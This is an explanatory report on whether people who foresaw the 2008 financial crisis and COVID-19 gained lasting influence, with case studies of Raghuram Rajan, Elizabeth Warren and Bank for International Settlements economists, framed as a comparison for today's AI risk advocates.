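# Did people who correctly warned of the 2008 financial crisis and of a pandemic gain lasting influence?

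## The warnings before 2008 and COVID-19, and what counts as lasting influence

The 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic both came after years of warnings. In this report, warners are people or institutions that predicted one of these crises beforehand, either publicly or inside an organisation. They included a chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, a hedge fund manager, several virologists and one of the richest men in the world. All were at least partly right, since the event happened roughly as they had described. Some took high office, some grew rich or famous, and others lost their jobs or drew public hostility. AI risk advocates now argue publicly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that this calls for immediate action. The earlier cases give some idea of what would happen to these advocates if they turned out to be right.

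### How the 2008 crisis worked

The 2008 crisis began in American housing. Weinberg's *The Great Recession and Its Aftermath* reports that average home prices more than doubled between 1998 and 2006, and that household mortgage debt rose from 61 to 97 percent of gross domestic product. Part of the new lending went to "subprime" borrowers, whom lenders had usually turned away because of weak credit or a small down payment. Lenders bundled these loans into pools and sold investors securities that drew their income from the borrowers' payments. Some securities in each pool absorbed the first losses, which made the rest look safe.

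This worked as long as house prices rose. A borrower who could not pay could sell the house at a gain or borrow more against its higher value, so investors lost little. When prices peaked, Duca explains in *Subprime Mortgage Crisis*, borrowers lost both options and losses mounted. New Century, a leading subprime lender, filed for bankruptcy in April 2007. Investors stopped funding risky mortgages, so fewer people could buy homes and prices fell further. By mid-2011, house prices had dropped by more than a fifth on average.

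A fall of that size in one market wrecked the banking system in 2008 because the banks had borrowed so heavily. Slate's *Hock Around the Clock* reports figures from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American panel on the causes of the crisis. By one measure, the five major investment banks held up to $40 of assets for every dollar of their own capital in 2007. At that ratio, a 2.5 percent fall in the value of the assets uses up all the capital. One of the five, Bear Stearns, had $11.8 billion of equity against $383.6 billion of liabilities, and was borrowing between $50 billion and $70 billion overnight. Overnight loans fall due the next day, so the financial firms that lent to Bear Stearns could bring it down by declining to renew them, as depositors can bring down a bank by withdrawing their money in a bank run.

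The run built up over about a year. In August 2007 money market investors grew wary of short-term debt backed by subprime mortgages. Bernanke (2012), who chaired the Federal Reserve throughout, later listed the main failures in a lecture: the forced sale of Bear Stearns on 16 March 2008, the government's takeover of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac on 7 September, and the bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers on 15 September. The next day the Federal Reserve lent to the insurer AIG to prevent its collapse. That same day, as Mishkin notes, investors ran on the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund of a kind savers treat as cash. Few people could tell which firms held the bad securities or who owed what to whom, and credit markets seized up. American output fell by 4.3 percent from peak to trough, and unemployment rose from under 5 percent to 10 percent.

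### The course of COVID-19

Health officials in Wuhan, China, reported a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019, the first entry in the World Health Organization's chronology, WHO (2020). China published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 12 January 2020, and Thailand confirmed the first case abroad a day later. China put Wuhan under quarantine on 23 January, according to AFP's *Covid-19* (2023). The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, when only 82 of the 7,818 confirmed cases worldwide were outside China. It first called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March.

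American regulators authorised the first vaccines in December 2020. UN News' *WHO chief declares end to COVID-19 as a global health emergency* (2023) reports that health services around the world had given more than 13.3 billion doses by the end of April 2023. The WHO ended the emergency on 5 May 2023. Governments reported 7.0 million deaths from the disease, but WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates the full toll for 2020 to 2023 at 22.1 million deaths above the number expected from earlier trends. That estimate includes deaths that nobody attributed to the virus and deaths from the disruption of health care.

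### Who gave the warnings

Six kinds of people gave warnings before the 2008 crisis and COVID-19. Official economists worked inside public institutions, as Raghuram Rajan did at the International Monetary Fund. Outside economists worked at universities and small institutes, many of them in heterodox economics, the schools outside the academic mainstream. One of these institutes, the Levy Economics Institute, predicted in April 2007 that American growth would slow almost to zero by 2008, according to its *Why some economists could see the crisis coming*. Investors bet their own and their clients' money on a crash. Bank staff who handled loans told their managers that the loans were bad.

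Before COVID-19, most of the warnings came from public health experts and the journalists who wrote about their work. *Experts warned of a pandemic decades ago. Why weren't we ready?* (Henig, 2020) traces them to about 1990, when the virologist Stephen Morse had just coined the term "emerging viruses". Morse and others warned that crowded cities, contact between people and animals, and air travel would let a new virus spread around the world. Philanthropists then brought the warnings to larger audiences. Bill Gates, who gave a widely watched talk on the subject in 2015, fits Australian Book Review's phrase "TED-talking billionaires".

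### Five things that "influence" can mean

A person who warned correctly can gain office, meaning a post with power over decisions. Their ideas can enter laws and rules, with or without their name attached. They can gain standing among peers, which shows in citations, appointments and prizes, or public attention, which brings interviews, book sales and followers. They can also gain money, either as a private fortune or as funding for their cause.

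The difference between office and ideas follows a distinction that the sociologists Daniel Hirschman and Elizabeth Popp Berman draw, on Oxford University Press's blog, between economists' direct and indirect influence. Experts have direct influence when a politician asks for their advice and follows it, or when they hold the deciding post themselves. Hirschman and Berman think this happens to a limited extent, mostly where politicians already regard a matter as technical or where nobody yet has a solution, as at the height of a financial crisis. Indirect influence works through tools and habits of thought. For example, once officials had a figure for gross domestic product, they began to argue about "the economy" as a single thing, and few of them needed to know which economists had devised the figure. On this account, a crisis gives experts an unusual chance of direct influence that may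 end with the emergency, while a new measure or rule can continue to affect policy after people forget who proposed it.

The investor Michael Burry gained money and attention but not access to policymakers, which shows that a person can have some of the five without others. In letters to clients in 2005 and 2006, he predicted that the mortgage market would melt down in the second half of 2007, and he bought insurance that would pay out if mortgage securities failed. His fund returned nearly 500 percent after fees between 2000 and 2008, against 3 percent for the American stock index, according to Law Street Media's *The Big Short Goes Long*. Michael Lewis's bestseller *The Big Short* then made him famous. In a New York Times article of April 2010, which Lawrence University's *Michael Burry Saw the Financial Crisis Coming. Why didn’t the Fed?* (2010) reprints, Burry complained that nobody in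 Washington had shown interest in how he reached his conclusions. Alan Greenspan, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, had dismissed those conclusions as a "statistical illusion".

Two years later Burry gave a harsher account in a speech at the University of California, Los Angeles, which Geerolf (2020) quotes. Burry said that within two weeks of the article, auditors were examining all six of his defunct funds. He said the inquiry commission demanded his emails back to 2003, the FBI visited, and it all cost him a million dollars. This is only Burry's account, and the order of events does not prove that the article caused the audits. An inquiry into the crisis also had good reason to want the records of someone who had profited from it. Still, officials who wanted his documents could also have asked for his reasoning, and by his account none did.

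Influence counts as lasting if it is still visible five years after the crisis and after at least one change of government. The five years ended in September 2013 for the financial crisis, counting from Lehman's failure, and in March 2025 for COVID-19, counting from the day the WHO first called it a pandemic. Because a post may depend on one president's favour, the change of government must come after the warner gains influence. Barack Obama took office four months after Lehman fell, so a warner he appointed had to keep some influence past January 2017 to pass. Some kinds of influence pass this test more easily than others. A rule stays in force until someone repeals it, and a fortune can last for decades without changing anyone's mind, but public attention fades unless the warner keeps earning it.

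### The warners nobody remembers

Any list of people who predicted a disaster is flawed because its compilers start from the disaster and look backwards. Suppose that 1,000 commentators each pick one of the next ten years at random and predict a crash for it. When a crash comes, about 100 of them will have named the right year by chance, and a journalist looking for people who saw it coming will find them. Greenspan's remark about Burry amounts to this argument. The argument is fair against a bare prediction, but it fits Burry's case poorly because luck does not easily explain how detailed his precautions were. He avoided Bear Stearns and Lehman as trading partners because he expected the crisis to ruin them, and he insisted on daily collateral in case the others could not pay.

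Many eminent people have raised false alarms, but people who ask how warners fare seldom count these warnings of an event that does not come in the period named. In the early 2000s, a large group of leading macroeconomists predicted the wrong crisis. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Macroeconomics Predicted the Wrong Crisis* describes how they expected China and other Asian countries to sell off the trillions of dollars in claims they had accumulated on the United States, making the dollar plunge and American interest rates soar. China did not sell, and in the panic of 2008 investors rushed into US government debt and the dollar rose. In the World Economic Forum's *Could the 2008 financial crisis have been predicted and avoided?*, one economist admits to having looked at these global imbalances "the wrong way" and so missed the main danger, which was bad financial regulation in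 the United States.

Others gave correct warnings but stayed obscure. Henig's book about emerging viruses, *A Dancing Matrix*, appeared a year before Richard Preston's *The Hot Zone* and Laurie Garrett's *The Coming Plague* and carried much the same message, but it did not sell in huge numbers as theirs did. A study of famous pandemic warners would therefore include Garrett and leave out Henig, even though accuracy had nothing to do with the difference.

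People whose warnings worked are the hardest to identify, because from the outside an averted danger looks like a false alarm. Big Think quotes a passage from a book on ignored warnings in which Garrett says, "You never get credit for correctly predicting an outbreak." If the countermeasures succeed, critics conclude that the expert exaggerated. The same thing may have happened to the economists who feared a Chinese sell-off. The Institute for New Economic Thinking concedes that their warnings could be why Henry Paulson, the treasury secretary in 2008, took such trouble to reassure Beijing.

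The first half of the book in which Garrett appears, *Warnings* (2017) by the former officials Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy, studies disasters that someone had foreseen and derives 24 signs that a warning deserves a hearing. Garber (2017), in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, lists some of them, such as an event that has never happened before and a predictor with an off-putting personality. But people who are wrong can be off-putting too, and cases drawn only from the successes cannot show how often. In *Book review* (2018), Bayesian Investor similarly complained that Clarke and Eddy chose their warnings well but did not manage to explain how. The second half of the book is better evidence, because it names seven future dangers before anyone knew the outcome. These included artificial intelligence and a pandemic, which came within three years.

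### Five views, and where they part

People draw different lessons from these cases. The most hopeful is that being right leads to office, as when Rajan went on to run India's central bank. Another is that the warner's position matters more than being right, and that ideas gain influence when insiders hold them. An example is macroprudential policy, which is regulation aimed at the stability of the whole financial system and not only of single banks. Its supporters included economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own.

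Others point out that little changed at the top, and conclude that the establishment survives its own mistakes. When the inquiry commission reported that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had been "ill prepared" for the crisis, the bank's former president, Timothy Geithner, was already treasury secretary. Some are more pessimistic, and believe that organisations punish people who warn from within and that the public turns on prominent warners, as part of it did on Gates after 2020. Still others doubt that warners have had less influence than they deserve. They argue that one correct prediction deserves little influence, and that a forecaster such as Nouriel Roubini should be judged on his whole record.

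Each of these views can be true of someone, since office, influence over rules, standing, fame and money often go to different people. But the views conflict on four matters of fact, one of which is who foresaw the crises. The finance professor Richard Herring told Knowledge at Wharton that many economists spotted the housing bubble but did not grasp what its collapse would do to the banks. Most of Henig's sources expected the next pandemic to be influenza. How much credit these people deserve depends on how accurate a prediction has to be.

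Another question is whether anyone gets credit even for a close prediction. Greenspan said of the housing bubble that "everybody missed it", while the inquiry commission found that those in charge had ignored or discounted warnings. If Greenspan's version becomes the accepted one, nobody will be rewarded for having warned. The hopeful view also depends on the gains lasting, and a government that creates an office in the year after a disaster may close it in the next budget. The remaining question is whether any of this applies to AI, where some of the people giving the warnings are also building the technology.

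## The view that being right leads to office: Rajan and Warren

Raghuram Rajan and Elizabeth Warren are the best evidence for the view that being right leads to office. Rajan, an economist, told a meeting of central bankers in August 2005 that changes in finance had made a catastrophic crisis more likely. Eight years later he was running India's central bank. Warren, a law professor, proposed a regulator for household loans in 2007. Congress created one in 2010, and she has sat in the Senate since 2013. It is hard to tell how much of this they owed to the crisis happening roughly as they had described, because both already had successful careers when they gave their warnings.

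### What Rajan argued at Jackson Hole

In August 2005, Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), spoke at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's annual symposium in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. The meeting honoured Alan Greenspan, who was about to retire as chairman of the Federal Reserve. According to *Finder of Financial Fault Lines* (Wallace 2015), Rajan had expected to find that the growth of financial markets had made banks safer, but the figures his staff assembled showed the opposite.

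Rajan (2005), in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, began with how financial managers are paid. In the 1950s and 1960s, bank managers earned mostly fixed salaries. They were cautious because bad loans could scare depositors into withdrawing their money, while good loans earned the managers little extra. By 2005, households had moved much of their savings into mutual funds, pension funds and similar institutions, whose managers earned more when they beat their competitors. Because a good year attracted many new investors and a bad year drove away only a few, these managers' pay rose steeply when they did well and fell mildly when they did badly. This gave them a reason to take more risk.

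Managers had a particular reason to take risks that investors could not see. Rajan worried most about "tail risks", which have a small chance of causing a severe loss and pay well the rest of the time. In the talk, Rajan gave the example of a manager who guarantees a debt in return for a regular premium. Suppose the manager guarantees $100 million of debt for $2 million a year, and each year there is a 1-in-30 chance that the borrower defaults and repays nothing. The expected loss is about $3.3 million a year, so the guarantee loses money on average. But there is a 71 percent chance of no default in ten years, in which case the fund shows a steady profit with no visible risk throughout.

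Managers also had a reason to copy one another. Those who buy what everyone else is buying cannot fall far behind their competitors, and if everyone loses money, they can blame the crash and find a job at another fund. In a boom, managers accept the small risk that prices will suddenly collapse, and worry less about it because their competitors are taking it too.

Low interest rates made both habits worse. Some institutions owed fixed payments and had to buy riskier investments to meet them when safe ones earned less. Hedge fund managers also had reason to seek higher yields, because they keep a share of their funds' returns. This buying could push prices up further and make a later fall sharper.

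In earlier crises banks had limited the damage. After Russia's crisis in 1998, many American companies could no longer sell short-term debt to investors. Money flowed into banks that looked safe, and those banks lent it to the companies. Rajan doubted that this would always work. Banks now sold many of their loans but usually kept the part that took the first losses, and they needed working markets to protect themselves against the complicated risks they still held. If those markets froze, investors might distrust the banks too, and the banks would have little spare money to lend, which is close to what happened in 2008.

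Rajan did not say when a crisis might happen. He said there might now be "a greater (albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic meltdown", and that nobody would know whether the worry was serious until something tested the system. He thought a credit shock might do more harm than a fall in share prices, but he did not say that American mortgages would cause it. When the podcaster Joseph Walker later asked him, in *Raghuram Rajan*, whether the speech had been a prediction, Rajan agreed that it gave no timing and called it a description of the world as he saw it. A few more calm years would not have proved him wrong, but he did explain how a crisis could happen, which is harder to get right by luck than a date.

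Rajan's remedies were tentative. He wanted central banks to consider how their interest rates affected risk-taking, and supervisors to watch hedge funds as well as banks. His most specific idea was that top managers should keep perhaps 10 percent of their pay in the assets they managed until a year after they left.

### How the audience responded

Donald Kohn, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, defended what he called the "Greenspan doctrine" in a prepared reply, *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (Kohn, 2005). The doctrine held that private interest and new technology generally make finance work better. Kohn accepted that some investors might be carrying more risk than before, but he thought the system as a whole was safer because the new products moved risk to people willing to bear it and gave borrowers access to more lenders. His main evidence was that output and inflation had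 varied less for twenty years, and that credit had continued to flow after the heavy stock market losses of the early 2000s. He also noted that Japan, which still relied on traditional banks, had suffered the worst financial troubles of any industrial economy.

Kohn also opposed regulating pay. He expected fund managers' employers to restrain them, since these firms planned to be in business for a long time. He also thought firms would get around any rule, and gave the example of a 1993 tax change that had encouraged companies to pay executives in stock options instead.

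The calm years could not settle the dispute, because tail risks can go unnoticed until they cause a loss. Rajan had made this point in his talk and asked whether the earlier shocks were large enough, and in the right places, to test the system. Kohn's trust in employers turned out to be the weaker part of his case, since Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers took ruinous risks despite a strong incentive to survive.

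Lawrence Summers, a former treasury secretary, was blunter than Kohn. Wallace quotes him calling Rajan's premise "slightly Luddite" and "largely misguided". The economist Paul Krugman later complained of "extreme condescension" towards Rajan, in a column that Credit Writedowns' *Who is Raghuram Rajan?* reproduces in part. Krugman thought only Alan Blinder of Princeton, who had defended Rajan, came out of the discussion with honour.

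The audience seems to have been less united than Krugman's account suggests. Kahn (2005) recorded in *The Greenspan Era*, the Kansas City Fed's summary, that participants disagreed about whether financial markets had become riskier. Rajan told Walker that two people from private firms approached Greenspan after the speech and urged him to stop them from taking these risks. A former governor of Australia's central bank had also told Walker that the bank liked the speech.

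### Rajan's career before and after the crisis

Rajan's career was rising quickly before anyone could know whether his warning was right. In January 2003 he won the American Finance Association's first Fischer Black Prize, for the leading finance researcher under 40. The IMF hired him as chief economist that August because it wanted more expertise in finance after the Asian crisis of the late 1990s. He was the youngest person to hold the job and the first from outside the West. When his contract ended in December 2006, he returned to the University of Chicago.

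He also began working for the Indian government early, chairing a committee on financial sector reform that reported in 2008. Wallace writes that he advised Prime Minister Manmohan Singh from Chicago for five years. He then spent a year as chief economic adviser in the finance ministry and became governor of the Reserve Bank of India in September 2013.

Meanwhile the crisis had raised his standing among economists. For *The contemporary Keynes* (2011), The Economist asked the more than 50 economists in its online forum which colleagues had the most important ideas for a post-crisis world. They named nearly 20 people. Nobody won a majority, but Rajan came first, ahead of Robert Shiller, Kenneth Rogoff, Barry Eichengreen and Nouriel Roubini. Since the start of 2009, the leading Western newspapers had mentioned Roubini far more often than any of the others, and Rajan the least.

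The magazine admitted that the sample was tiny. It also linked Rajan's first place to his 2010 book *Fault Lines* and did not mention the Jackson Hole paper. In the book he argued that rising inequality had led politicians to encourage easy credit. Some of his standing therefore came from explaining the crisis after it happened. That explanation was less secure than his original warning, and years later he told Walker that the politicians' intentions were still "the missing piece".

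As governor, Rajan stabilised the rupee, brought inflation down sharply and rebuilt India's foreign currency reserves. Indian newspapers called him a "rock star". The government that had appointed him lost power in May 2014, and he stayed on under the new prime minister, Narendra Modi. In May 2016 Subramanian Swamy, a member of parliament from Modi's party, asked Modi to dismiss him. Swamy complained that high interest rates were hurting industry, and called Rajan "mentally not fully Indian". The next month Rajan told his staff that he would return to academia when his three-year term ended in September, although he had been open to staying. Modi defended Rajan's patriotism only after that announcement. The dispute had nothing to do with the 2005 speech, and having been right about the financial system did not protect Rajan.

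Rajan still passes the test for lasting influence, since he held office five years after Lehman's collapse and for more than two years under a new government. His clearest legacy in India is the formal inflation target it adopted while he was governor, after the committee he chaired had recommended that the central bank concentrate on low and stable inflation. He has since taught at Chicago, and in 2020 the head of the IMF put him on a panel of outside advisers. His warning has also remained famous, and in August 2026 The Week's *How an Indian predicted at Jackson Hole a future danger* retold the story for Indian readers.

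### How much vindication added

Some journalists connected Rajan's appointment in India with his warning. The day after the announcement, Chu wrote in *Last laugh for the luddite* that Rajan's claim to have foreseen the crisis was "unimpeachable". Business Standard's *India envy* suggested that he might be better qualified than Summers to run the Federal Reserve. It praised him for speaking out while he held a top official post, whereas most others who foresaw the crisis had criticised from outside.

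But India's government had other reasons to choose Rajan. He had written its plan for financial reform, had advised the prime minister for years and was already working in the finance ministry. Kaushik Basu, the previous chief economic adviser, became chief economist of the World Bank without having famously predicted a crash. Being right about the crisis probably helped Rajan most by improving his reputation abroad, because the rupee was falling in 2013 and India needed a governor whom foreign investors would trust. There is little sign that he became a candidate because of it.

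Rajan's critics also did well. Summers directed the White House's National Economic Council until 2010, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*, and in 2013 he was a leading candidate to run the Federal Reserve before he withdrew. Kohn became the Federal Reserve's vice chairman in 2006. At a 2014 event transcribed in Third Way's *Inside the Federal Reserve* (2014), the host introduced him as one of the most influential members in its history. Being wrong about Rajan's paper evidently did not keep either of them from power. The comparison is a little unfair to the view that being right leads to office, since Rajan is an Indian citizen and may not have wanted an American post.

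### Warren and the consumer bureau

Warren taught bankruptcy law at Harvard and studied why families went broke. In a 2007 essay in the journal *Democracy*, she pointed out that nobody could sell Americans a toaster with a one-in-five chance of burning down the house, but lenders could sell them a mortgage with the same chance of putting them out of their home. She proposed a Financial Product Safety Commission, modelled on the agency that regulates toasters and other household goods. Her warning was narrower than Rajan's, because she described what bad loans did to borrowers but did not explain how the losses could bring down the banking system.

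In November 2008 Congress put Warren on the panel overseeing its bank rescue, and she became chair. The next year President Obama included a consumer agency in his financial reform plan, and in July 2010 he signed the law creating the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau took over powers that Congress had divided among seven agencies, most of which had other priorities. The Federal Reserve funds it, so it does not need Congress to approve its budget each year.

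Warren never became the bureau's director. Obama put her in charge of setting it up, but Senate Republicans opposed her, and in July 2011 he nominated Richard Cordray, a former attorney general of Ohio. Warren ran for the Senate in Massachusetts instead. She won in November 2012, has been re-elected twice, and has stayed in office through three changes of party in the White House.

The bureau itself has been less secure. In 2025 the Trump administration tried to dismiss most of its staff and cut off its funding. A federal court blocked the dismissals that March, and an appeals court upheld the order in June 2026 (Berry, 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). By then the administration wanted to cut nearly two-thirds of the workforce. In July, a judge approved an agreement between the bureau and its union to pause mass layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent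 director (Berry, 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*).

The administration's choice for that post was Brian Johnson, an executive at the bank Capital One who had been the bureau's deputy director during Trump's first term. A Senate committee backed him by 13 votes to 11 on 17 September, according to Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026). If the full Senate confirms him, he will decide whether to revive the plan for mass dismissals. Separately, 22 state attorneys general had sued over the bureau's funding in December 2025. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office announced their victory on 28 September in *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded* (2026). Two other judges had already reached similar decisions, according to Berry's *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*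 (2026). The bureau still existed in late 2026, but under an administration that had tried to dismantle it.

### Whether a ready proposal matters more than a correct warning

Rajan came closer than Warren to describing the actual crisis, but Warren had more effect on American law. One explanation is that she had a proposal ready. She had described an agency, its purpose and an existing model for it, so legislators had something to work from when the crisis made them want to act. Rajan told his audience that he would only speculate about what to do. His record in India fits this explanation, since his most durable policy there began as a written recommendation and had little to do with his warning.

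Warren's plan also needed a sympathetic president and large Democratic majorities in Congress, and without the crisis it would probably have remained a journal article. Other people had plans in 2007 that came to nothing, and those people are as easy to forget as the warners who stayed obscure. A proposal can also provoke opposition that a general warning about risk would not, because a new regulator threatens particular businesses. The fight over the bureau's powers helped to keep Warren from becoming its director.

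Writing Warren's proposal for the bureau into law gave it some protection that Rajan lacked. Modi's government could end Rajan's tenure by letting his term run out, but a president can abolish the bureau only by persuading Congress to repeal the law that created it.

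## The view that ideas win when insiders hold them: the Bank for International Settlements

In August 2003, two years before Rajan's talk, Claudio Borio and William White, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), warned the Jackson Hole symposium that low inflation did not protect an economy from financial crises. Several of the leading American economists present rejected their advice. By the end of 2010, the world's main bank regulators had agreed to adopt a tool that Borio's colleagues had helped to design. This is the best evidence for the view that ideas gain influence when people inside policy-making institutions hold them. But Borio and White's advice about interest rates had much less effect.

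### What the BIS economists argued

The BIS opened in Basel, Switzerland, in 1930. The central banks that own it use it as their bank and as a meeting place. It has no power over any country's policy, but it hosts the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where national regulators agree on how much capital international banks should have. Baker (2020) explains in *Tower of Contrarian Thinking* that the BIS funds itself and gets data from its member central banks, which leaves its economists fairly free to choose what they study.

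White spent 22 years at the Bank of Canada before joining the BIS in 1994, according to INET's *William White*. He ran its economics department from 1995 until June 2008, and Borio later held the same post.

They began by explaining how a lending boom feeds itself. When banks lend more, buyers bid up the prices of houses and shares. Borrowers then have more valuable collateral, so banks lend them even more. Suppose a bank lends up to 80 percent of a house's value, which is $160,000 on a $200,000 house. If the price rises to $250,000, the bank can lend $200,000 under the same rule and look no more exposed than before. If the price then falls back to $200,000, the loan equals the full value of the house and the bank has no margin of safety.

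In a recession the process reverses. One bank can protect itself by lending less, but if every bank does so, the recession deepens and more borrowers default. Economists call this tendency to exaggerate booms and busts "procyclicality". Regulators who check each bank separately can miss it, because the danger comes from what the banks do together. Borio (2014), in *Macroprudential frameworks*, compared the older approach to a speed limit that stays the same whatever the traffic. The BIS's alternative was macroprudential policy. The word "macroprudential" dates from a Basel Committee meeting in 1979, but few people outside the BIS used it for the next twenty years.

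Central banks at the time raised interest rates mainly when they expected inflation. White (2008) pointed out in *Past financial crises, the current financial turmoil* that several of the worst crises had followed periods of little inflation. American prices were falling in the late 1920s, Japanese prices were rising very slowly in the late 1980s, and inflation in Southeast Asia averaged only about 4 percent when its crisis began in 1997. A central bank that watched only inflation could therefore let a dangerous boom run for years. Stable prices might even encourage the boom by making investors think the economy had become safer.

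Borio and White concluded that regulators should make banks build up capital in good times to draw on in bad times. They also argued that central banks should "lean against" booms by raising interest rates when credit and asset prices grew too fast, even if inflation was low.

Like Rajan, they described how a crisis could happen but did not give a date. But the BIS also had a warning sign that others could check. In 2002 Borio and his colleague Philip Lowe reported that the best signal of a coming crisis was a ratio of credit to GDP more than 4 percentage points above its trend, combined with share prices more than 40 percent above theirs. BIS economists added property prices in 2009, once they had the data, and raised the thresholds, so the later version had some benefit of hindsight.

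### How central bankers received the warning

Andrew Crockett, the head of the BIS, first tried to persuade the Basel Committee by letter. In October 1999 he asked its chairman, William McDonough of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, whether capital rules restrained lending in recessions but failed to restrain it in booms. The committee sent a discouraging ten-page reply in March 2000. It said that regulators should generally reinforce the signals from banks' own risk models, and it feared that easier rules in a downturn would encourage weak banks to gamble.

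At the time, the committee was preparing Basel II, an agreement that gave these models a larger role in setting capital requirements. The models tended to rate loans as safer in a boom, so banks would need less capital just as the danger grew. Crockett made the disagreement public in two speeches in 2000, which he called "deliberately provocative". Baker reports that a leading Federal Reserve official complained to senior people at the BIS about the speeches' content and tone. A group of academics connected with the London School of Economics raised similar objections to Basel II in 2001, but the committee made only small adjustments.

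Borio and White had no more success at Jackson Hole with their paper *Whither monetary and financial stability* (2004). Mark Gertler of New York University, the invited respondent, doubted that their indicators could predict crises reliably. He blamed financial instability mainly on poor regulation and saw no evidence that raising interest rates early would do much good. Greenspan and Ben Bernanke thought that using interest rates to restrain a bubble would be counterproductive. In the discussion that followed, the word "procyclicality" was used only once, by Borio.

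The objection about interest rates was serious, because raising them slows the whole economy to reduce a danger that may never materialise. But the critics hardly discussed Borio and White's main claim, that markets themselves produce cycles of excessive risk.

White lost some standing by persisting. Baker (2017), in *Esteem as Professional Currency and Consolidation*, recounts that people at the Federal Reserve nicknamed him "merry sunshine". Balzli and Schiessl (2009), in *The Man Nobody Wanted to Hear*, a profile published after the crash, describe central bankers who had preferred to listen to Greenspan. But working at the BIS let White lose an argument with Greenspan, the world's most powerful central banker, and still run his department until he retired. Officials at the Bank of England had begun to think along similar lines, but they kept their research private because they saw no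 audience for it inside or outside the bank.

### The "insiders' coup d'état"

Macroprudential ideas moved from the sidelines to the centre of financial regulation within six months, starting in late 2008. Baker (2013), in *The New Political Economy of the Macroprudential Ideational Shift*, calls this an "insiders' coup d'état" and attributes its success to four conditions, all of which the BIS met: presence, position, promotion and plausibility.

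Being insiders helped BIS economists because governments wanted answers quickly and the BIS already had some. In April 2008 the Financial Stability Forum, an international group of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, asked for more work on procyclicality. BIS economists had been studying it for eight years, and nobody else had done nearly as much. The Forum's report on the subject, published a year later, took most of its conceptual section from a BIS note. The Bank of England also had private research it could bring out. "We already had the ideas in our knap sack," one of its officials told Baker.

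The BIS's economists and their allies were also well placed to influence the new rules. The BIS hosted the committees that wrote them, and its staff could brief the committees. Tiff Macklem of Canada's finance ministry and Rakesh Mohan of the Reserve Bank of India led the working group that prepared regulatory reforms for the G20 group of the world's largest economies. Both came from central banks where these ideas already had support. In February 2009 their group recommended that regulators acquire macroprudential tools. White had retired by then, but he briefed the Canadian and German teams.

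Supporters did much of the promotion in person. The economists Charles Goodhart, John Eatwell and Avinash Persaud won over Adair Turner months before he became head of Britain's financial regulator. Goodhart, Persaud and Crockett then wrote the Geneva Report of 2009 with the prominent academics Markus Brunnermeier and Hyun Song Shin. One Bank of England official thought this report did more than any other to persuade central bankers, because its authors were so well regarded. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of Canada, publicly credited White with having foreseen the crisis.

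The crash made the BIS's view plausible because it resembled what the BIS had described. People who believed that markets usually price risk correctly struggled to explain why so many prices had collapsed together. In April 2009 the Financial Stability Forum made 17 recommendations and addressed 11 of them to the Basel Committee. The first was to develop a capital requirement that rises in booms, which the committee had opposed nine years earlier.

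On this account, being right met only one of the four conditions. An outsider who had described the crisis equally well would have been just as plausible after Lehman's collapse, but would have lacked colleagues on the committees and a decade of research for those committees to use.

The account warrants some caution. Baker derived the four conditions from one success, so we cannot learn from them how often insiders with good ideas fail. He relied partly on confidential interviews with BIS staff and central bankers, who may overrate their own persistence, and Borio co-edited the book that contains the 2020 chapter. As Baker emphasises, macroprudential policy also benefited central banks by giving them new powers and research programmes when the crash had damaged their reputation. They might have been harder to persuade if the BIS had wanted to take powers away from them.

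### The countercyclical capital buffer

The Basel Committee's new agreement, Basel III, included a "countercyclical capital buffer". This is extra capital that regulators require of banks during a credit boom and release when the boom ends, so that banks can absorb losses without cutting their lending. Regulators start with the credit-to-GDP gap when setting the buffer. To find the gap, economists divide all lending to households and businesses by gross domestic product and subtract the ratio's long-run trend. If credit is 156 percent of GDP and the trend is 150 percent, the gap is 6 percentage points.

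The Basel guide turns the gap into a requirement, which it expresses as a share of risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones. The buffer is zero if the gap is 2 points or less, and 2.5 percent if the gap is 10 points or more. Between those limits it rises in a straight line:

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

A gap of 6 points is halfway between the limits, so the buffer is 1.25 percent. A bank with $400 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another $5 billion of capital. Regulators do not have to follow the formula, and the committee expected them to use their judgement as well.

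The buffer nearly disappeared during drafting. An official from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York chaired the first group, and many members could not see how a rule would vary with economic conditions. The Basel Committee's most senior members received the group's draft, asked where the countercyclical part was, and gave the work to a second group under a Canadian chair. The BIS had already worked out a scheme with the Bank of Spain. Nobody had another concrete proposal, so the credit-to-GDP gap "went unopposed", according to Baker. Having a plan ready helped the BIS, as it helped Warren with the consumer bureau.

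The result was still modest. The United States successfully insisted that the buffer not be compulsory. Many BIS staff recognised that 2.5 percent would do little to slow a boom, but hoped that announcing it might make investors more careful. Well before the crisis, Spain had begun requiring its banks to set aside extra money in good years, yet some still needed a European rescue in 2012.

### How far the reform went

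Switzerland was among the first countries to use the buffer, and its experience showed how hard it is to act in a boom. The central bank had to overcome open opposition from the Swiss banking supervisor to activate it, and Borio found in 2014 that the buffer seemed to have had little effect on the price or amount of lending. White had foreseen this kind of opposition to acting in a boom in March 2008. He expected the people growing rich from a boom to lobby against restraint, and officials to fear that the public would blame them for the downturn that followed.

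Britain raised its buffer to 1 percent in 2018, cut it to zero when COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, and had raised it to 2 percent by July 2023. Most other European countries have since used it too. Many now keep a positive rate in ordinary times instead of waiting for a boom, which makes the BIS's gap less important than its economists had intended. In the United States, where the 2008 crisis began, the Federal Reserve completed its own version in 2016 but had never set it above zero by the end of 2025.

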